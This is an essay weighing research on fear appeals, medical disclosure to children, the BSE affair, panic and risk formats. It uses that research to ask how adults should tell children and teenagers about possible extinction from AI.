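Combining attitudes and intentions with behaviour also hides an important difference, which was clearer in a 2024 climate experiment by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues. They tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a gloomy message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. Others included asking people to write a letter to someone in a future generation and trying to make climate change seem closer to home. The team measured whether people believed in climate change, supported climate policies and were willing to share information about it on social media. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers had real trees planted in return.

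The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share the most, by about 12%. Other interventions did more to change beliefs and win support for policies, but even the best raised these by less than 3%. None of the 11 interventions made people do more of the tedious work, and several made them do less, perhaps because the intervention had already used up some of their time and patience.

Sharing a post takes almost no effort, and it relieves the feeling that one ought to do something. If AI warnings work the same way, we should expect a frightening message to get an enormous number of views, and those views don't show whether anyone did anything that took more effort than sharing. They may even be a bad sign for teenagers, because people who share a warning to do something about the danger also spread fear, usually without suggesting how to respond.

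### Which warnings about AI do people find most compelling?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether extinction warnings lead people to act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

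Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24, the youngest group in the survey, ranked it fourth of six themes. Teenagers might therefore also be a little more receptive to extinction warnings than their parents are.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with anything unconnected to their own experience. Another explanation, based on Witte's model, is that people saw nothing they could do about extinction, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

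The method has other limits. Participants compared messages but did not have to act on them, so nobody knows how many would have contacted a representative. Ranking also forces one theme to come last, even if all six are persuasive. With only three messages per theme, a single badly worded one can lower the average. This happened with mental health, which scored much lower because of one line about a chatbot therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore". A different writer might have produced better messages about extinction.

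Even the winning theme may not lead to much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. A worker who reads about job losses and signs up for a course has responded to the threat, but not in the way Trippenbach and colleagues want. They hope to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI, and they regard jobs and children as better themes for this than extinction.

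Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, which is doubtful because the telephone surveys that Crossen and colleagues reported found little effect on support for a nuclear freeze. Their evidence on internet searches is more interesting. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and famous open letters, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to AI chatbots. Coverage of these deaths seems to have raised more interest in regulating AI than warnings about humanity had, although a search is weak evidence of how someone will vote.

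The reaction to Coxon's post makes it hard to maintain that extinction warnings fail to get the public's attention, although Trippenbach and colleagues could reasonably say so in 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar message test since September 2026, so it is unclear whether extinction would still rank last.

### Hardly any of these people were minors

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from adults. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, a platform for adult participants, The Argument polled registered voters, and the average participant in the 63-country experiment was about 39. Researchers who study fear appeals have mostly tested university students and older adults. None of the studies of AI messages reports separate results for people under 18.

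Teenagers differ from adults in ways that could matter here, probably most of all in efficacy. They can't vote, they have little money to give, and few of them work at or with the companies building AI. An adult who hears a warning can at least vote, but a fifteen-year-old has nothing to do unless the warning mentions something possible at her age, such as learning enough to work on the problem later. She can also respond in ways that a 50-year-old can't, because she has more of her life still to plan. The students Ng described, who wanted no part in AI, had acted on the warning, at least by ruling out a career. Ng counted this as harm, but someone who agrees with Coxon might count it as the warning's one clear success.

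## Does keeping bad news from people protect them?

Some adults would rather teenagers did not hear that AI could cause human extinction. This would be shielding, which means keeping a disturbing possibility from people, or playing it down, to protect them. Doctors shielded children with cancer for decades, and British ministers did something similar for people who ate beef. Many of the children found out anyway, and the ministers lost the public's trust. But trials that helped parents tell children the truth show little sign that knowing improved the children's mental health. There are also still good reasons not to bring up extinction with a six-year-old.

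### How doctors stopped hiding cancer from children

Until the 1960s, doctors usually didn't tell children they had cancer, or at least hid that it could kill them, because they thought the news would only add to the children's suffering. In the late 1960s a growing number of doctors began to argue for openness, and by the late 1980s the usual advice had changed from "never tell" to "always tell".

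Doctors who treated adults changed their minds at about the same time. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues put similar questions to doctors in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. There was too little research on distress to explain such a complete reversal. Patients had begun to demand a say in their treatment. Treatment had also improved, which made it easier to give children bad news because there was some good news to go with it. Leukaemia killed almost every child who had it in the 1950s, but by the late 1980s most survived.

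Eugenia Waechter, an American nurse, had found signs that silence wasn't protecting children. In a study published in 1971, she asked 64 children aged 6 to 10 to make up stories about pictures. Sixteen of them had a fatal illness, and only two of the sixteen had talked to their parents about their fear of dying. Yet 63% of the stories the sixteen told had to do with death, and they were about twice as anxious as other children in hospital. Some may simply have felt very ill, but it is hard to believe that none suspected they might die.

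Claflin and Barbarin (1991), in *Does "Telling" Less Protect More?*, examined whether telling young children less spared them some distress. They asked 43 children with cancer what adults had told them at diagnosis and how stressful the illness was. The 18 children under nine had been told much less than the 15 aged 9 to 14 and the 10 adolescents, but they reported similar levels of distress. Claflin and Barbarin concluded that silence doesn't hide the most distressing parts of the illness. This makes sense, because a child with cancer has injections and misses her friends whatever adults tell her.

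However, the comparison can't separate the effect of silence from the effect of age. The younger children had fewer mental strategies for coping, so they might have been more distressed than the older ones if adults had told them everything. If so, saying less did protect them. The groups were also so small that only a large difference in distress would have shown up reliably.

For *Talking about death with children who have severe malignant disease* (2004), Kreicbergs, Valdimarsdottir and colleagues tried to contact every parent in Sweden who had lost a child to cancer between 1992 and 1997, and 449 of the 561 eligible parents answered. None of the 147 who had talked with their child about death regretted it, while 69 of the 258 who had not (27%) wished they had. Regret at not having talked was much more common among parents who had sensed that their child knew she was dying (47%) than among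 those who had not (13%).

These figures describe how parents felt roughly four to nine years after the death, and nobody could ask the children. A mother may find it unbearable to think that one of her last conversations with her son was a mistake. Even so, if regret were at all common among parents who had talked, at least a few of the 147 should have admitted to it. Parents who sensed that their child knew were also far more likely to talk (50% against 13%), so many of the 147 were probably confirming something the child already suspected. The study shows much less about the effect of bringing up death with a child who has no idea.

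### What children conclude when adults say nothing

Children whose *parents* are seriously ill are a closer comparison for AI, because the danger isn't in the child's own body and adults have more chance of hiding it. Even so, adults often fail to hide it. *Communication with Children and Adolescents about the Diagnosis of a Life Threatening Condition* (Dalton, Rapa and colleagues, 2019) describes a Chinese survey of 626 children aged 6 to 17 whose parents had HIV. Fewer than 40% had heard about it from their parents, but at least 85% of the others knew something was wrong from what they had seen or what other people had said.

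Children who have to make sense of someone's illness alone can get it badly wrong. Some think that hair loss from chemotherapy means the disease is getting worse, and others believe that they caused the illness or will catch it. Sara Taub, who co-wrote guidance on childhood illness for the American Academy of Pediatrics (2023), says that children who overhear fragments may put together stories "that are more frightening than reality". Similarly, a ten-year-old who overhears that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" has no way of knowing that other experts disagree.

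Silence can also make a child seem to be coping. The anthropologist Myra Bluebond-Langner, who spent months with dying children on an American leukaemia ward in the 1970s, found that they often knew they were dying but pretended not to because they could see that their parents needed it. Dalton and colleagues describe the same thing in families where the mother had breast cancer. Fathers hid their feelings and believed they had fully reassured the children, but the children noticed how their fathers felt, stayed worried and hid their worry too. Parents who preferred not to talk about their illness took a lack of questions to mean that their child was doing well.

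People can resent those who hid bad news from them when they learn the truth. Bereaved adolescents in Zimbabwe spoke of "hatred" towards relatives who had kept a parent's illness from them. In a Swedish survey of 622 young adults who had lost a parent as teenagers, 98% thought that teenagers should know when a parent is about to die, but only 59% had been told. Teenagers probably wouldn't feel as strongly about a parent who had failed to mention a disputed forecast about AI, though they might be more resentful if the parent had dismissed the forecast while privately believing it.

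### Does the truth make children feel better?

Many of the studies in Dalton and colleagues' review suggest that children who know are better off, but several don't. Among 135 children of American mothers with HIV, symptoms of depression fell after the mothers told them. In a British study of 80 children with a parent who had cancer, communication made no difference to anxiety or behaviour. In South Africa, adolescents whose mothers had told them about having HIV had more behavioural problems. Findings on partial information also conflict. In a Greek study, children with vague or partial information about a parent's multiple sclerosis had more difficulties than those who knew everything or nothing, but in a South African study, partial information about HIV was associated with fewer problems than none.

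The Communication Initiative's *Communication with Children and Adolescents about the Diagnosis of Their Own Life-Threatening Condition* summarizes a companion review on children who are ill themselves, and the findings are similar. Studies have found benefits of communication, "although this is not universal". Researchers also rarely define openness, so a father who reads out survival rates and a father who asks his daughter what she is afraid of can both count as open.

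Parents who tell their children bad news may be calmer, or closer to them, than parents who don't, and in nearly all of this research either difference could explain why the children are happier. Randomised trials can avoid this problem, and researchers have run several with families affected by HIV. One involved South African mothers with HIV and 464 of their children, aged 6 to 10. Some mothers received six counselling sessions at home to help them tell their children about their diagnosis, and the others received one session at a clinic. More of the mothers counselled at home told their children, but the two groups of children did not differ in mental health.

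According to *Interventions to address the mental health of adolescents and young adults*, a trial in Kenya followed 285 children aged 10 to 14 who had HIV themselves, along with their caregivers. After two years, the children whose families had received counselling were no more or less depressed than the others. In *Factors associated with caregiver compliance to an HIV disclosure intervention*, Magill, Nyandiko and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of knowing from the effect of the counselling. They looked at the 130 children who had not known about their HIV at the start and who completed the study. The trial had randomly assigned which clinics offered counselling, and counselling made caregivers more likely to tell the child, so the researchers could use the random assignment to estimate how knowing affected the children. They found no significant effect on depression or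 behaviour at any point over two years.

With 130 children, Magill and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Their method also assumes that counselling affected the children only by getting adults to tell them, which is doubtful because the programme included support groups for children who knew.

*Sankofa pediatric HIV disclosure intervention did not worsen depression scores in children* (Radcliffe, Sam and colleagues, 2020) followed up 157 children in Ghana about five years after their caregivers had joined a similar programme. The children's average depression score had fallen from 5.2 to 3.4 out of 30, and scores did not differ significantly overall between children who knew they had HIV and those who didn't. The study had no comparison group outside the programme. Radcliffe and colleagues also write that children who knew scored lower at 48 weeks, but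 their figures show these children scoring 1.25 points higher. If the figures are right, the news may have made the children a little sadder for a while.

The harm that parents feared has mostly not appeared, and neither has a clear benefit to mood. How families talk may matter more than whether parents disclose the illness. In a small American trial that taught mothers with HIV to communicate better, the children became less anxious and less depressed, although only a third of the mothers revealed their diagnosis during the study. The strongest practical reason for telling a sick child about her illness is that she is more likely to take her pills if she knows what they are for.

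Not all children want to know everything, either. For *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* (2025), Christianson, Reeves and colleagues interviewed 25 patients aged 12 to 25 with at most an even chance of survival, along with 40 parents and 20 doctors. Nearly all the patients and parents wanted to hear the prognosis, but several did not, some of them to protect their peace of mind. Most interviewees thought doctors should ask before telling. Doctors can also tell part of the truth. MDedge's *Should children know the severity of their disease?* describes a 15-year-old with a spinal tumour that was likely to cause paralysis within weeks, whose parents wanted no talk of the prognosis. The doctors said that moving around might become harder and asked about the teenager's goals, and the family discussed bringing forward a trip to see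 the Statue of Liberty.

### The minister and the beefburger

Governments have also tried to protect people from alarming news. In November 1986 British government scientists identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Nobody knew if people could catch it by eating beef. In February 1989 a committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged this very unlikely, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong.

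In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. This suggested that BSE could spread to other species, and some schools stopped serving beef. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by offering a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter Cordelia in front of the press. By most accounts she turned it down, and he took a bite himself.

Until 20 March 1996, ministers kept telling the public that beef was safe. That day the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. Beef sales collapsed, and the European Union banned British beef exports. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

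A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they were so anxious to prevent an irrational scare that they presented a provisional scientific opinion as settled. The inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". When the announcement came in 1996, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The inquiry advised that trust depends on openness, which includes admitting uncertainty.

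The reassurance may also have made beef less safe. The government banned the riskiest parts of the cow from human food in 1989, but the inquiry found that it had not properly explained the possible danger to the people enforcing the ban. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to take care to remove all of the spinal cord.

Some reassurances turn out to be true, but those don't lead to public inquiries, so the famous cases are mostly disasters like BSE. The BSE affair still shows a risk that officials tend to overlook, which is that people feel betrayed when a reassurance turns out to be false. Gummer could have said that scientists thought beef was probably safe, explained what the government was doing in case they were wrong, and added that he still ate it himself. The news in 1996 would then have been just as bad, but less of a betrayal. People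 who tell teenagers that extinction from AI is science fiction are taking the same risk. So are people who give a date for the end of the world, because a teenager who is still alive after that date may stop listening to warnings about AI altogether.

### What candour costs

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one in an article on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a single figure on a subject such as unemployment or the number of tigers in India. Others read the same figure with a range around it, or with a statement that the true number might be higher or lower.

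People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. Most of that drop came from the versions that expressed uncertainty in words, while a numerical range barely reduced trust. An expert who thinks there is a 5% to 20% chance of disaster will therefore probably lose little trust by saying so, and may lose more by saying that "nobody can be sure".

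But Van der Bles and colleagues tested ranges from a single source, whereas the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from experts contradicting one another. In a 2020 review of research on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that stating a margin of error usually had neutral or positive effects, but that open disagreement between experts tended to reduce people's belief in the science or their trust in it. Experts can't talk honestly about AI risk without mentioning that they disagree, so they will probably lose some trust however well they express their numbers.

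Research on vaccines showed the downside of candour more clearly. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Some participants read an open description of a vaccine's drawbacks, some read an open description of its good points, and others read a vague, reassuring message.

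People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated, which could lead to more deaths in a pandemic, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, as officials hope it will, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more appealing. A health authority with a flawed vaccine has to choose between more vaccinations this month and more trust in the long run, and Petersen and colleagues' results don't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

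A teacher who speaks openly about AI may face a similar choice. Some pupils may leave the lesson more worried than if she had said everything would be fine. They may also be more likely to believe her later, when she tells them a viral post is exaggerated. Both groups of researchers studied adults reading short texts, so this is a guess about classrooms.

### Do people panic when they hear the truth?

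People have often withheld bad news mainly because they feared it would cause panic, and ministers worried about this throughout the BSE affair. In everyday speech, "panic" can mean anything from a bad mood to a stampede. Sociologists who study disasters usually use it to mean desperate flight by people who have stopped caring what happens to anyone else, and they have found that such flight is rare.

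Enrico Quarantelli, who began interviewing disaster survivors around 1950, argued that people panic when they believe that their way out is closing and that nobody will help them. Trapped miners, who can see that there is no way out, usually stay calm. By this account, a warning of human extinction is unlikely to cause this kind of panic, because people would see no way to escape.

Later disasters have mostly supported Quarantelli. People inside the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 had good reason to panic, but survivors described orderly queues on the stairs and strangers helping each other down. Investigators from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that more than 99% of those below the floors the planes hit got out alive.

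The best-known story of a public panic is largely a myth. On 30 October 1938, Orson Welles broadcast a radio play of *The War of the Worlds* styled as live news reports of a Martian invasion, and newspapers described terror across the United States. In a 2013 article for Slate, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow report that a ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2% listening to the play. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that the audience was much larger and that about 1.2 million people were frightened or disturbed, but people could be disturbed by the play without running into the street.

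Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that it is often officials who panic. Because officials expect the public to behave badly, they hold back information that people could use to protect themselves. The BSE inquiry described something similar.

But people can behave sensibly and still be very distressed. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's authorities mistakenly sent a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct it. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver (2020), in *This Is Not a Drill*, found that anxious language in tweets from Hawaii kept rising until the correction. Users who had sounded the least anxious before the alert remained slightly more anxious than usual for at least two days, while those who had sounded the most anxious calmed down almost at once. Critics of extinction warnings are worried about depressed students, not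 riots, so they could accept everything the sociologists have found without changing their minds.

### How far this carries over to AI

The best arguments for telling children that they have cancer apply only weakly to AI risk. A child with cancer can feel that she is ill and has to cooperate with her treatment. If nobody tells her the diagnosis, she has to explain her hair loss to herself, and she might stop taking her pills. The diagnosis is also close to certain and concerns her personally, while extinction from AI is a disputed possibility that a child can't see or do much about.

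Huntington's disease may be a better comparison, because it shows that many sensible adults would rather not know about a catastrophe they can't prevent. It is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age, and anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test can show who will, but for decades doctors could do nothing to slow the disease, and fewer than one in five people at risk in the United Kingdom have taken the test.

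People who do learn bad news often cope well. In a Canadian study published in 1992, Sandi Wiggins and colleagues followed 135 people in a testing programme for Huntington's. A year later, those who had learned that they would probably develop the disease were less depressed than those who had declined the test or received an unclear result. Bad news seemed easier to live with than uncertainty, at least for people who had volunteered for testing. This isn't much comfort for teenagers who are worried about AI, because a candid expert can only tell them that the danger is uncertain, and the people who remained uncertain fared worst in Wiggins' study.

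The difficulty of keeping a secret does carry over from medicine. Jacob Coxon's post has been viewed 150 million times, and most teenagers with a phone could come across the idea of extinction whatever their parents decide. Adults can still choose whether a teenager has anyone to discuss it with.

### The case for shielding young children

The argument for shielding is much stronger for a child of six. She probably hasn't seen the warnings, so she has no reason to imagine something worse if adults don't mention them. Children begin to understand death at about five and understand it fully at around ten, according to The Communication Initiative's summary. A one in ten chance of something happening within a decade would also mean very little to her. The information might frighten her, she can't use it, and she loses nothing by getting it at 12 instead.

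Medicine also allows this kind of shielding. Guidelines advise doctors not to test healthy children for Huntington's disease, partly so that the children can decide as adults whether they want to know. Doctors who argue for openness with sick children mostly mean illnesses that are already changing the child's life. Whatever legal right children have to information, little if anything in this research would oblige a parent to tell a happy seven-year-old that some scientists expect AI to kill everyone.

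But this kind of shielding can only be temporary. It stops working when an older brother mentions killer robots at dinner, or when the child notices that her mother has been crying over her phone. It also depends on adults leaving things out, not denying them. Dalton and colleagues advise parents who are ill to tell a child only true things that they can add to later. A father whose daughter asks if AI will kill everyone could give her an answer he won't have to take back when she is 14: some people are worried about that, others think it won't happen, and a lot of grown-ups are working to keep AI safe.

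## Should teenagers be told about AI risk differently from adults?

Tailoring means changing the form, setting, detail or content of a message to suit its audience. People who argue about tailoring for teenagers often have different changes in mind. An adult who tailors a message about AI risk can change four things:

- whether to raise the subject, or wait for the teenager to ask
- what to claim, for example "about 5%" or "it won't happen"
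- how to put it, including the words, the numbers and what comes first
- what support to offer, such as time for questions or a chat the next day

The evidence gives adults reasons to adjust the wording and support they give anyone under 18, and to avoid raising the subject with young children, but no reason to give teenagers a different estimate of the risk. A teacher who thinks there is a one in ten chance of extinction is lying if she tells her class it is impossible. If she tells them her real estimate, draws it as a pie chart and stays afterwards to talk, she has tailored the message a good deal without changing the claim.

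### Who wants what

Some adults want to protect young people from what they regard as speculation. LeCun and Ng haven't proposed a rule about what to tell teenagers, but if the warnings are baseless and make students miserable, adults should presumably stop repeating them. Karnal and Kreiter (2026), in *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, worry that as talk of AI gets darker, people will stop noticing what is starting to go right. But this kind of protection stops working once a teenager has a phone, and a speculative danger can still deserve a mention, as full nuclear war does even though it has never happened.

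Others would give teenagers the same facts as adults in a more suitable form. People who write advice for parents usually take this view, but changing the form can also change the content. For example, a father who leaves out every number when talking to his ten-year-old also leaves out most of what the experts claimed.

A few people would treat older teenagers as adults, as British law already does for some medical decisions. *How should risk be communicated to children* (Ulph, Townsend and Glazebrook, 2009) describes the Gillick case, which established that a doctor may prescribe contraception to a child under 16 without her parents' knowledge if she shows that she understands the choice and its consequences. If a 15-year-old can make that decision, it is hard to argue that she is too young to hear a forecast about AI risk. But the doctor checks that she understands before prescribing,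 and nobody does that before she sees a viral post.

Youth groups want young people to have a say. In 2024, TIME interviewed Saheb Gulati, 17, and Jason Hausenloy, 19, about the Center for Youth and AI, which they had founded. Gulati argued that his generation understands AI's effects on society better because it grew up with digital technology. In 2023, Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth group Encode Justice, was the youngest person at a White House meeting on AI.

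These groups have mostly asked for influence over policy, not over how adults word their warnings, but teenagers could help with the wording too. They would probably notice sooner than a teacher which parts sound patronising. However, the groups are not neutral (Encode Justice campaigned for the Californian safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed), and a 17-year-old who runs an organisation may have little idea what scares a shy 13-year-old. Nobody appears to have tested whether teenagers find warnings less upsetting when other teenagers write them.

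### What changes between 10 and 18

In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which people need for logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did not until after 18. They concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for matters that mostly require thinking than for matters that require self-control.

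If they are right, the setting in which older teenagers read about AI risk may matter more than the content. A 16-year-old reading in a quiet moment could weigh the arguments about as well as an adult, but she would cope less well than an adult with scrolling through hundreds of frightened replies to Coxon's post at midnight.

Sixteen is only a rough guide. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* combines four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive functions, the skills people use to plan, keep information in mind and resist impulses, improved fastest between 10 and 15 and settled at adult levels between 18 and 20. The two studies used different tests, which may explain the different ages, but both suggest that a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old differ more than a 17-year-old and a 20-year-old do. A single message for all teenagers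 will therefore suit some of them badly.

These are averages, and plenty of 14-year-olds have more self-control than some adults. The researchers also tested thinking and restraint, not how people of different ages react to frightening news, so they can't say at what age a child can hear about extinction without losing sleep.

### Percentages, pie charts and "probably"

Experts usually express AI risk as a probability, and many people find probabilities hard to understand. To learn how best to explain genetic risks to children, Ulph and colleagues showed 106 English children aged 7 to 11 pictures of three cups, each labelled with its chance of hiding a ball, and asked which cup had the highest chance. Each child had three tries with each kind of label.

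| How the label showed the chance | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Pie chart | 2.70 |
| Percentage | 2.37 |
| "1 in 10" | 1.92 |
| "1:10" | 1.88 |
| A mixture of formats | 1.29 |

Words such as "rarely" worked about as well as pie charts for choosing a cup. But that only required knowing which of three cups was most likely, which is easier than knowing how likely one thing is. Words are bad at conveying how likely one thing is. Ulph and colleagues cite a survey in which people gave very different percentages for the same expressions. The answers varied most among those aged 10 to 15, and people had most trouble telling "possibly" from "probably". A 13-year-old who hears that AI will "possibly" kill everyone may therefore think that it probably will.

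The poor result for mixed formats matters for teachers because experts on AI give their estimates in many different formats. If a class has to compare "more than 10%" with "one in six" and "very unlikely", some pupils will get the order wrong. The teacher should convert all the estimates to percentages first, or draw them.

The format of an estimate also affects how large the risk feels. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people thought a risk was higher when they read it as a number out of 1,000 than as the equivalent probability. The gap narrowed when they also got some context. Telling teenagers that 50 worlds out of 1,000 end in disaster could therefore alarm them more than giving the same estimate as 5%. A writer who wants to inform them would do better to put the 5% beside other risks.

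*Heuristics and biases* describes two studies in which numeracy, meaning skill with basic probabilities, predicted sound reasoning better than age did, so age is not the best guide to who will understand AI risk. A 14-year-old who likes maths may grasp a 5% risk better than her father. A teacher would need only ten minutes to explain what 5% means, using rain or football, before she mentions extinction.

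### Does gentler news help?

Constructive journalism includes possible solutions and positive emotions in stories about bad events. In *Preadolescents’ Emotional and Prosocial Responses to Negative TV News* (2017), Kleemans, Schlindwein and Dohmen tested it on 336 Dutch children aged 9 to 13. They worked with the producers of a children's news programme to make two versions of a three-minute broadcast about the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Both began with the same footage of the destruction and the same death toll.

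The constructive version then showed foreign rescue teams on their way, two children happy that their grandparents were safe, and a girl who had found her lost dog. In the other version, the search was going badly, the same two children were sad that they couldn't visit their grandparents, and a man standing in the wreckage talked about the victims.

On scales from 0 to 100, the children's negative feelings rose by about 7 points after the constructive version and 10 after the bleaker one. Their positive feelings fell by about 18 and 23 points respectively. The differences between the two versions are small, around 0.2 standard deviations, and less certain than they look. Kleemans and colleagues assigned 14 whole classes to the versions but analysed the results as if they had assigned each child separately, so one or two cheerful classes could have produced much of the difference.

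About half of the children then discussed the broadcast in groups of three or four. Among those who had watched the bleaker version, the children who discussed it felt better than those who didn't. However, the researchers measured the first group's feelings after the discussion and the other children's straight after the broadcast, so the children who discussed it had also had more time to recover.

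*Children's Emotions after Exposure to News* (Ebbinkhuijsen, Bevelander and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison, between children who chatted online with other children about the news and children who chatted about something else or solved a puzzle. Those who chatted about the news recovered less. Chatting online isn't the same as talking in a classroom, but teachers shouldn't assume that frightened pupils will calm each other down.

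Making news less upsetting may make children less willing to help. Dutch researchers showed 468 children different versions of a report on a factory collapse in Bangladesh, then gave each child a euro and let them donate any part of it. Children who saw a version about what governments and clothing brands were doing felt less bad than those who saw the bleakest version, but they donated an average of 23 cents, compared with 39 cents. They may have thought someone else was dealing with the problem.

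An adult who talks about AI has to make the same choice. "Lots of clever people are working on it" may be what a frightened 10-year-old needs to hear, but a 17-year-old may take it as a reason to forget about the problem. Adults can also honestly offer less good news about AI than the producers could about the tsunami. The tsunami was over, but the danger from AI, if it is real, lies ahead. Evan Hubinger said in September that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

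### Should a lesson come with a content warning?

A school planning a lesson on extinction might consider warning pupils first. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, combined 12 studies of such warnings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, people who read a warning felt more anxious before they saw the material and were just as distressed afterwards as people who had not read one. They were no more likely to avoid the material, and they understood it equally well. Bridgland's explanation is that most warnings alert people that they may be upset but include no advice on what to do about it.

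Young people seem to treat warnings much as other people do. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who came across a warning looked at the material anyway and said they were curious. A label such as "disturbing: AI extinction" on a video might attract teenagers.

A plain description of what is coming may be better than a general warning. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2025), people who read a short description of a hidden image were no more distressed than those who saw only a general warning. A teacher could say on Monday, "On Thursday we'll talk about why some scientists think AI could be dangerous to everyone, and why others disagree." A pupil who is already struggling would then have three days to speak to the teacher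 or ask to sit somewhere else. Researchers have mostly tested warnings on people about to read or watch something alone, so it is only a sensible guess that this would work in a classroom.

### What children have a right to know

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) covers everyone under 18. Almost every country has ratified it, though the United States has not. Three of its articles are relevant to this question.

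- **Article 12** gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them. Adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.
- **Article 13** gives them freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Governments may restrict it only by law, and only where this is necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals.
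- **Article 17** requires governments to ensure that children have access to information from a range of sources. It also asks them to encourage guidelines that protect children from material "injurious to his or her well-being".

Someone who wants to shield teenagers could appeal to Article 17 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which encourages guidelines to protect children from harmful material. But governments have to bear in mind Article 13, the right to seek and receive information, when they draw up those guidelines. Article 13 could therefore support candour, and access is the rule while protection needs a justification. These duties fall on governments, while Articles 5 and 18 leave the guidance of a child to her parents, in line with her "evolving capacities". A mother who doesn't mention extinction to her eight-year-old therefore doesn't violate the Convention, but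 a government that tried to stop 16-year-olds from reading about it would have a much weaker case.

UN experts have published an opinion on climate change, but no equivalent on AI extinction. In *General comment No. 26 (2023) on children’s rights and the environment*, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wrote that children have a right to accurate and reliable information about environmental harm, including its causes and effects. The Committee wants governments to share this information in ways that suit children's ages and capacities, and wants teaching materials to be scientifically accurate and age-appropriate. It also linked environmental harm to depression and eco-anxiety in children. It asked health and education authorities to respond to this distress and did not suggest withholding the information.

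The Committee also involved young people, as youth AI groups ask. It worked with 12 advisers aged 11 to 17 and received 16,331 contributions from children in 121 countries. Its approach is harder to apply to AI, because accurate information has to include experts' disagreement about whether extinction is a realistic danger.

### Paternalism, and whether it matters if the warnings are true

Paternalism means limiting someone's choices or knowledge for their own good, without their agreement. Few people object when a father keeps a five-year-old away from a war film, but paternalism becomes harder to defend as children get older and better able to judge their own interests. Withholding information also differs from other kinds of paternalism, such as setting a curfew, because teenagers can't argue with their parents about a danger that nobody has mentioned to them.

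One reasonable test of what to tell a young person about AI risk is whether she would later approve of the choice, once she knew about it. A 14-year-old who learns that her parents said nothing about extinction when she was six will probably think they were right. An 18-year-old who learns that her teachers knew about the debate and told her the subject was silly may feel that they treated her like a child. Adults should also be honest about their motives, since a parent who avoids the subject may be sparing himself an awkward conversation rather than protecting his child.

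People who want restraint usually also think the warnings are false, which makes their case easier because a false warning would distress teenagers without helping them. But restraint can be right even when a warning is true. If astronomers were certain that an asteroid would destroy the Earth next week, many parents would say nothing to a four-year-old, because she could do nothing with the news except be afraid.

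Whether AI is likely to cause extinction should decide what adults claim about the risk, and it affects how much distress is worth causing. But it doesn't settle whether they should raise the subject with a particular child. That also depends on whether she has already heard about it, how she is likely to take it, and what she could do with the knowledge. For example, a teacher has good reason to bring up even a false prediction if half the class has already seen it.

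### Counting bad weeks

Suppose a school talks to 1,000 pupils about extinction from AI. The talk distresses some of them and causes them some bad weeks. Others had already seen the warnings and were worrying alone, and the talk spares them some bad weeks. On this measure, the talk is worth having if it prevents more bad weeks than it causes.

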